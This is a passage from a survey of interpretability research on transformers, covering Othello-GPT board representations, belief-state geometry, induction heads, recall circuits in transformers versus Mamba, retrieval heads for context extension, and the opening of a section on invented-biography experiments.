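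Patching only a few directions can mislead, so it helps that Feucht and colleagues also identified the neurons involved. They found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that MLP layer, account for most of the layer's contribution to the task. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs in each group add up to an arrow whose angle encodes the sum's remainder after division by that period. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, since 22 leaves remainder 2 when divided by either. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In about 17 of the 28, on the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one weighted sum responds to the starting point and the other to the number being added, which resembles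 the products in the clock's second step. For a single period, then, the model does something very like what the small transformer does, but it uses this to build ordinary base-10 addition, which it reuses for every task.

This indirect method introduces errors. For steps of up to 12 months, the model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. For many of the questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion, and they studied only one model.

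## Looking for the board in a model trained on Othello moves

The legal moves in Othello depend on where the pieces are, but a list of earlier moves doesn't show the current board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict moves from such lists and looked inside it for a representation of the board. Researchers often call this kind of representation a world model, and they still disagree about whether this transformer has one.

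### Training on lists of moves

Li and colleagues chose Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. The players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, black or white. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. A disc can change colour many times, so the colour on a square may depend on moves made much earlier and elsewhere on the board.

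The model, Othello-GPT, receives each game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each disc placed. Nothing in the input shows that B4 is next to C4, or that there is a board. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and it represents each token with 512 numbers. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

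On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

### Reading the board from the activations

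Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, did far better than the linear probes on the trained networks but hardly better on the untrained one. This makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probes computed the board themselves from traces of the move list.

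### Editing the board

The researchers edited the activations to test whether the model used the board that the probes decoded. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified E6 as black, then let the model finish its computation. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

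If *N* moves are legal on the edited board, the model should rank those *N* moves highest. The researchers counted the moves that its top *N* wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they didn't edit the activations.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The list of moves stays the same and only the activations change, so if the predictions change to fit the new board, the model must be using what the probe reads. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited boards, so the model cannot have learned from any training game which moves follow them. It made 0.06 errors on average, against 2.59 without the edit.

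### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels instead. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, compared with 75% for one trained on black and white.

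The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can recover. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, where 1 means black and −1 means white. Even if the activations contain both *m* and *t* in a simple form, a linear probe can't recover the colour, because it can add its inputs but not multiply them. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product.

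The relative labels also suit the task because Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a model that stores the board this way needs only one set of rules. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations in every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method, while removing a disc from the board left 0.02.

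A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher chose the wrong property. Multiplication modulo a prime similarly looked disorganised until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. Such a neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, so whether a researcher calls the representation linear depends on which quantity they consider natural.

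High accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, since the list of moves reveals much of the board even if the flips are ignored. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, so it picks up the effects of flips.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the position by replaying the game move by move, as a person would. Each update depends on the result of the one before, so a transformer would need a layer for each move, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board in some other way.

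Othello-GPT may track the board with many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are already occupied. It then shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. The rule covers a single spot on the board and doesn't check whether the discs form a trapped line, so other parts of the network have to correct it when there is no such line. Critics therefore describe Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues did with arithmetic in language models.

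Singh and colleagues measured how common such neurons are. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They also switched off the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

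The model may not always need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified all the legal moves before the layer where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. Towards the end, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

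Local rules are compatible with a representation of the board, because the model can use them to compute it. They would be evidence against a coherent world model if they often contradicted each other, so that the model treated the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it.

### Whether equal positions get equal treatment

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the share of legal predictions is a poor measure of a model's world model. They illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

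"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests. One takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The other takes two different positions and checks whether the model recognizes which continuations are legal in one but not the other.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on equal positions, and on different positions it recognised essentially all the distinguishing continuations. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same two tests. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal moves chosen at random, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

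People sometimes cite these results against Othello-GPT in general, but the version that most researchers study passed the tests. The two versions' training games differ in number and in how the players chose their moves, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

The same tests show that a successful probe guarantees little. The researchers also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. In the best of these models, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, yet the model scored only 0.50 on a test of whether it treats two routes to the same place as allowing the same continuations. The street map implied by the model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that pass over other streets.

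Chess models fare worse than Othello-GPT. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and had an opponent play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded at least once against every model, and in 97.2% of games against one trained on 10 million random games. When that model's preferred moves were used for both sides, with any illegal moves by white corrected, it made an illegal reply in 17.2% of games.

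Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that picked the moves on which a board probe was most wrong. If the model relied on the decoded board, this should have done more damage than random moves. It did less, with a success rate of 54.1% against the same model, compared with 67.3% for random moves. They conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read only the last layer, where a model may already have discarded information it no longer needs for its next move.

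### Using the board for something new

A model might represent the board well enough to predict moves but not use that representation when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets that gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1. They checked whether a model gave the same label to different games that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71. The trained model was worse at giving different labels to different positions, scoring 0.62 compared with the untrained model's 0.84.

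When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They suggest that the models group positions by their legal moves and recover only enough of the board to work out those moves.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the top predictions of these models were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original model, so their boards may have been less complete to begin with. Second, the test measures what a model picks up most readily during fine-tuning, so it can miss a board that the model has and uses to choose moves.

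### Replies and later work

Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which the hidden state of the process, here the board, can be reconstructed. By this definition, there is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model, regardless of whether it computes the board with a few general rules or thousands of local ones. If a world model must also be the basis on which Othello-GPT learns new tasks, the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't have one.

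Chawla and colleagues report that Yuan and Søgaard replicated the original finding across architectures and training setups in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

Chawla and colleagues then trained models on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, the trapped discs disappear. The mixed models did not represent the board separately for each game. Editing the board in a variant worked almost as well with probe directions from ordinary Othello as with the variant's own.

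Another experiment trained a model on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The model had learned the same structure twice under different names, which would be surprising if it had learned only which tokens tend to follow which.

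In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) look for more structure within a single board. Their probes treat squares and labels as distinct concepts, whereas ordinary linear probes use a separate direction for every combination of a square and a label.

The model follows the rules least reliably late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues had found that their board probes also become less accurate towards the end.

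Cao and colleagues then gave the model games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could also tell apart moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves made out of turn. The researchers also scored each move by how far the activations shifted from the previous move, which requires no trained probe. This score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. They did not test whether the model uses any of this information.

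### Belief states, where theory chooses the target

Researchers had to discover that "mine" and "yours" were the right labels for Othello, but for data from a hidden Markov process, they can work out from theory what a probe should look for before training a model. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, it emits a token and moves to its next state, which may be the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

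*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Its three states can be named "zero", "one" and "random" after the digit that comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third.

Suppose the first digit is 1. The process can't have been in "zero", and it was twice as likely to have been in "one" as in "random". It has since moved to its next state, so the observer now gives "random" a probability of two thirds and "zero" one third. If the next digit is also 1, only "random" can have produced it, and the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

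This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If *η* is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, the new one after token *x* is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of *T*⁽ˣ⁾ in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so dividing makes the new probabilities add up to one.

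With three hidden states, an observer's belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens would represent these points in its activations in the same arrangement, which a linear map could recover. The activations would then represent the observer's uncertainty as well as the most likely hidden state.

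They tested it on a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer reproduced the fractal closely. A map fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on held-out data. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

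Belief states contain more than the next token's probabilities. In the cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, an observer who has seen only 0 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has seen only 1 0 knows that either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, with equal odds. Both observers consider 0 and 1 equally likely as the next digit, but they have different expectations for the digits after it.

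The researchers tested whether transformers keep such distinctions by using a second process, which emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to see the full arrangement, because the last layer no longer needs distinctions that don't affect the next token.

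*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a general reason for this geometry, which is that contexts with similar belief states lead to similar predictions about the whole future. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows that a transformer can approximate the belief state without processing tokens one after another. It can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so the number of layers required grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

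Researchers have also looked for belief states in models that handle ordinary text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives language models sequences from hidden Markov processes in the prompt. It compares the models with predictors that use only the last few tokens, because a model could predict well from those tokens alone, without tracking belief states.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered one language model through eight hidden states arranged in a ring while it wrote documents, then trained a second model on those documents. A linear map could read an ideal observer's beliefs from the second model's activations. But the map also worked fairly well on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often without learning their order in the ring, because a long enough stretch of text reveals the current state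 by itself. The paper attributes only the difference between the two models, about 0.08 in *R*², to knowledge of how one state leads to the next.

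## Recall from context, induction heads and the comparison of architectures

To predict Othello moves, a model has to work out a board that its input never shows. Many other predictions need only a lookup, in which the model finds something earlier in the sequence and repeats what came with it. Researchers isolate this ability with associative recall. The model reads several pairs, each made of a key and a value, then sees one of the keys again and must give its value. After the sequence

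A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the correct next token is 3. Every sequence pairs keys and values afresh, so the model can't memorise the answer during training and has to find it in the context.

### Two heads that recall a value

A transformer can solve this task with two attention heads in different layers.

1. At every position, the first head attends to the position just before and copies the identity of the token there. The activations at the 3 now record that C came before it, and the activations at the 9 record that F did.

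2. At the final C, the second head looks for a position whose recorded previous token is C. Only the 3 has that record, so nearly all the attention goes there. The head copies the 3 and raises its score as the next token.

The second head is an induction head, and the two together form an induction circuit. The circuit needs two layers because a first-layer head's attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, and the representation at the 3 does not yet include the information that it followed a C.

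In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by its behaviour, so they can look for one in any transformer. They give the model a sequence of random tokens twice, because knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. The definition doesn't specify how earlier layers prepare the match. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

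### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, and proposed that induction heads account for most of it in transformers of any size.

They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

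The predictions changed as copying would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Both changes could still have a common cause. At this stage a model may simply be learning to combine its layers, which would allow many mechanisms to form at once. To test the link more directly, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. They replaced the key *k*ⱼ that each head uses for position *j* (unrelated to the keys in associative recall) with a mixture,

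*s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where the model learns the proportion *s*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A position can now match a query because of the token before it, with no help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

Ablations gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small transformers without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. It also fell in small models with MLP layers, but the size of that drop is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers can interact. The researchers ran no ablations on their largest models. In one of these, with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding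 words in a translation. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they don't show how large that role is.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a small synthetic task to study how the circuit forms. A transformer first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its context. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99%, just as induction circuits formed. Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while leaving the second layer's activations intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. This fits the two-step account, in which the first head affects the output only through the second.

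A model trained on recall may also learn a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) describes a model whose training sequences varied so little that it mostly learned to attend from position 9 to position 5, where the answer always was. With more varied sequences, matching by content dominated. Only matching by content carries over to sequences with a different layout, but the added variety requires longer training sequences. The purpose of all three of these works is explanation.

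### Few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and then a new case. Researchers often took induction heads to be the main mechanism for this as well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

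To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the head's average output. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. In the others, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removes heads that carry some task information. Ablating induction heads at first seemed to hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. When the top function-vector heads were spared,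 however, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

Some of the earlier work still holds despite these results. On the original measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. The two groups had used "in-context learning" to mean different abilities. The comparison also depends on model size, since both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

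Many function-vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, ablations of a fully trained model would understate how much induction heads had contributed.

### Why recall became a test of architectures

Recall tasks also help researchers decide which kind of network to build. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Singh (2026) notes in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* that this can account for most of the computation when a model runs on texts of 128,000 tokens. State space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each new token, so their computation grows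 only in proportion to length.

The drawback is that the summary has to hold everything the model may need later, whereas a transformer can look back at the original tokens. State space models can have excellent perplexity and still be poor at copying from their context, since most tokens in ordinary text don't require exact copying. Associative recall shows this weakness in small models that take little compute to train. In the harder multi-query version, the model has to recall the values paired with several keys in one sequence. Recall tests have also guided the design of architectures such as Based, which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute.

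These tests usually measure only accuracy. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used a form of activation patching to study how each architecture produces its answers. They trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on sequences of 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, with one question per sequence.

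In the example above, they would replace the first C with another key, which makes the question unanswerable. They would then restore the original activations at a single position, just before the second layer, and check whether the model again gives the correct answer. If restoring the activations at the 3 is enough, the first layer has attached the key to its value, as an induction circuit requires. If restoring them at the final C is enough, the first layer has retrieved the answer. If restoring them works only at the first C, the second layer must do the retrieval.

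The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest version of five of the architectures.

| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
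| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The transformer and Based attach the key to the value in one layer and retrieve it in the next. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena have the answer after a single layer. H3 and BaseConv hardly learned the task. Training one-layer models confirmed the difference between the first two groups. The transformer and Based failed, while Mamba reached 96% accuracy, compared with 91% for its two-layer version.

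### What Mamba does inside one layer

In the first version of their paper, Arora and colleagues concluded from such results that Mamba does not learn induction. They changed this conclusion after examining Mamba's layers. Before Mamba updates its summary, a short convolution mixes the activations at each position with those at the three positions before it. When the researchers shrank this window to the current token, Mamba could no longer learn associative recall, but a window of two tokens was enough.

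They then replaced the key as before and restored only the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about the key had moved to the next key, which is the F in the example. The convolution makes the association there, and the state space component retrieves it later. Arora and colleagues now count this as induction, because association and retrieval are separate steps even though they happen within one layer. The revision partly reflects a broader definition, but it also shows that the first intervention was too coarse, since patching between layers can't reveal steps inside them.

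The researchers also designed Associative Treecall, a task in which position is a less reliable guide. A random grammar produces strings with a tree structure, and the model has to name the symbol above a given one in the tree. The distance between the two symbols in the string varies, as it can between related words in a sentence, such as "John" and "chicken" in "John had some chicken". Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at this task, including the transformer. Yet the interventions again showed that the transformer attached keys to values between its layers, while Mamba retrieved directly. Without its short convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4%, but it switched to a two-layer method like the transformer's.

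Accuracy can't distinguish these methods because both produce the right token on the sequences tested, but the difference can matter when the task changes. Earlier theoretical work found that direct retrieval has less capacity than induction as the amount to remember grows, and one model may depend on a component that another can do without. But a different mechanism isn't always less general. When Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs in Treecall, transformers and Mamba both generalised better than most other architectures. All the models were small and trained only on synthetic tasks, so the work offers an explanation that could inform the design of better models but doesn't yet show that it does. Short convolutions have other uses, including in the Canon layers that appear in research on invented biographies.

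### Looking right and looking left

Induction retrieves the token to the right of an earlier match. A very similar circuit could retrieve the one to the left. Suppose 3 appears again after the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9, and the model must output C. The previous-token head has recorded C at the first 3, so a second head can find that 3 and copy the record. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) call this second head an anti-induction head in *Born a Transformer*, where they ask whether pretrained models are equally good at retrieving in both directions.

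They first worked out what to expect from the architecture, using a restricted programming language that describes computations transformers can perform. If a task has a program in this language, then under certain assumptions a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. In theory, the direction made no difference, but repeated tokens did. If a token occurs several times, a transformer should be able to learn a general way to find the token next to its first occurrence, but not the one next to its last. Likewise, it should learn to copy strings without repeated tokens at any length, but not strings with repeats.

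The pretrained models did favour one direction. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 characters. Every model was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. This was also true when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" can't have caused the difference. Similarly, in a practical task, the Llama models listed software changes almost perfectly in the order given, but did worse when they had to reverse it.

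Ablations linked this imbalance to the two circuits. Removing induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, while removing anti-induction heads did the reverse. The imbalance probably arises because induction is more often useful for predicting ordinary text, though the researchers did not examine the training text.

They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each retrieval and copying task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. But the model still lost accuracy on the four tasks where, according to the theory, it could not generalise to longer inputs. It was perfect on the six where the theory predicted it could.

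Larger models showed a related weakness without fine-tuning. When they copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, almost all their errors began after a token that had earlier been followed by a different one. In such cases, an induction head has no single correct position to attend to. The study is mainly explanatory, but the result is also useful in practice because it distinguishes a bias that more training can remove from an error that may require an external copying tool. The fine-tuning evidence comes from only one model.

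### Training induction heads on purpose

If induction heads help a model use its context, a developer might add data that strengthens them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this idea by adding copying exercises to ordinary pretraining text. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again, either in the same order or reversed. At the start of training, half of the text examples had an exercise before them, and this share then fell steadily to zero.

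They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, giving the models with exercises the same amount of training computation as those trained on text alone. The exercises reliably made induction heads more active but brought little benefit. At 1 billion parameters, the best version with exercises averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for text alone. On simple few-shot tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained on text alone did best.

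Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and models trained only on text had the largest relative drop. Those models seem to concentrate the useful computation in a few heads, while the exercises spread similar activity over heads that the model can do without. Some of the damage may come from removing heads that also carry function vectors. Even so, more induction activity did not guarantee a better model, which is also a reason to be cautious about attributing gains from pre-pretraining, a short phase of training before ordinary text, to better retrieval.

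The reversed exercises had even less effect. Anti-induction scores stayed near zero at every size, although Veitsman and colleagues had strengthened those heads through fine-tuning. One obvious difference between the experiments, among many, is that fine-tuning trained the model only on backward copying, while in pretraining the exercises were a small addition to text that mostly rewards forward copying.

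### Retrieval heads and long documents

Synthetic data may be more useful for teaching a model that already handles short texts to find information in long ones, for which suitable training examples are expensive to write. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) investigate why some synthetic data work better than others, both to explain the difference and to improve models.

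They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to extend their context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, changing only the attention heads. The three target tasks were MDQA, in which one of many paragraphs contains the answer to a question; MuSiQue, which requires the model to combine three facts; and SummHay Citation, which requires it to identify the two documents that support a statement. For each task, they made several artificial datasets, most of which used text from a language model or sentences padded with repeated filler. Only the most abstract, "symbolic" versions were fully procedural, and these contained no natural language. The symbolic version of MuSiQue consisted of dictionaries of random four-letter codes, where the value found in one dictionary is the name of the next one to consult.

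The table shows the Llama model's F1 scores on the real tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Fine-tuning data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best artificial dataset | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

No single recipe was best for all three tasks, and more realistic data were not always better. On MDQA, invented four-letter names worked better than real ones. An earlier study had found that training on a simple symbolic dictionary could work better than training on real data for this kind of task, but it used contexts of only 4,000 tokens and fewer training examples.

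To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues looked at retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from anywhere in the context and include induction heads as a special case. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they checked whether a head attended most to that same token in the passage containing the answer. The head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens for which it did so, averaged over many examples. For SummHay Citation, they instead looked for heads that attend to the supporting text.

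In the Llama models trained for MuSiQue, between 76% and 87% of the retrieval heads that emerged from each artificial dataset also emerged from real data, but the artificial datasets missed many of the heads that emerged from real data. The researchers calculated the share of real-data heads that each artificial dataset recovered and compared it with performance on the real task. For Llama, the rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.75 for MuSiQue and 1.00 for SummHay Citation, but only 0.22 for MDQA. For Mistral, the correlations were 0.40, 0.82 and 0.16. Each correlation was calculated from a handful of datasets, so the exact values are uncertain.

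The researchers patched activations from the model trained on real data into the MDQA model trained on symbolic data, at heads that scored above zero in both. The patched model's F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when they patched the same number of random heads. Training on symbolic data had therefore developed relevant heads, but the model had not learned to use them well on real text. The advantage of the shared heads was less consistent elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole Llama model instead of only its attention heads, patching the heads that the artificial data had missed worked best in slightly more cases.

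In a plain-language summary of *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, the researchers suggest that developers could use the overlap to predict success early and filter out ineffective data. However, measuring the overlap requires a model already trained on real examples of the task, and even then the prediction could fail, because the correlation on MDQA was weak.

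## What invented biographies show about storing facts

An induction head copies from the prompt, but a model asked where someone was born has to draw on its weights if the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Ordinary web text makes it hard to study how facts get into the weights, because the training data may already contain the question along with its answer. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoid this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. They choose every fact, how often the model sees it and how it is worded. Their experiments appear in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers published as numbered parts.

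### Memorising a biography and answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 people with random names and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where they work. The first five are independent of one another, and the sixth is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A program turns the attributes into English with about 50 sentence templates for each. A biography in this style might read:

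"Nora Quill Hartman was born on May 3, 1971. She grew up in Tulsa, Oklahoma. She attended Rice University. She majored in music. She worked for Delta Air Lines. Her job was in Atlanta, Georgia."

The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on everyone's biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as which company a person worked for. Finally, they asked it the same questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

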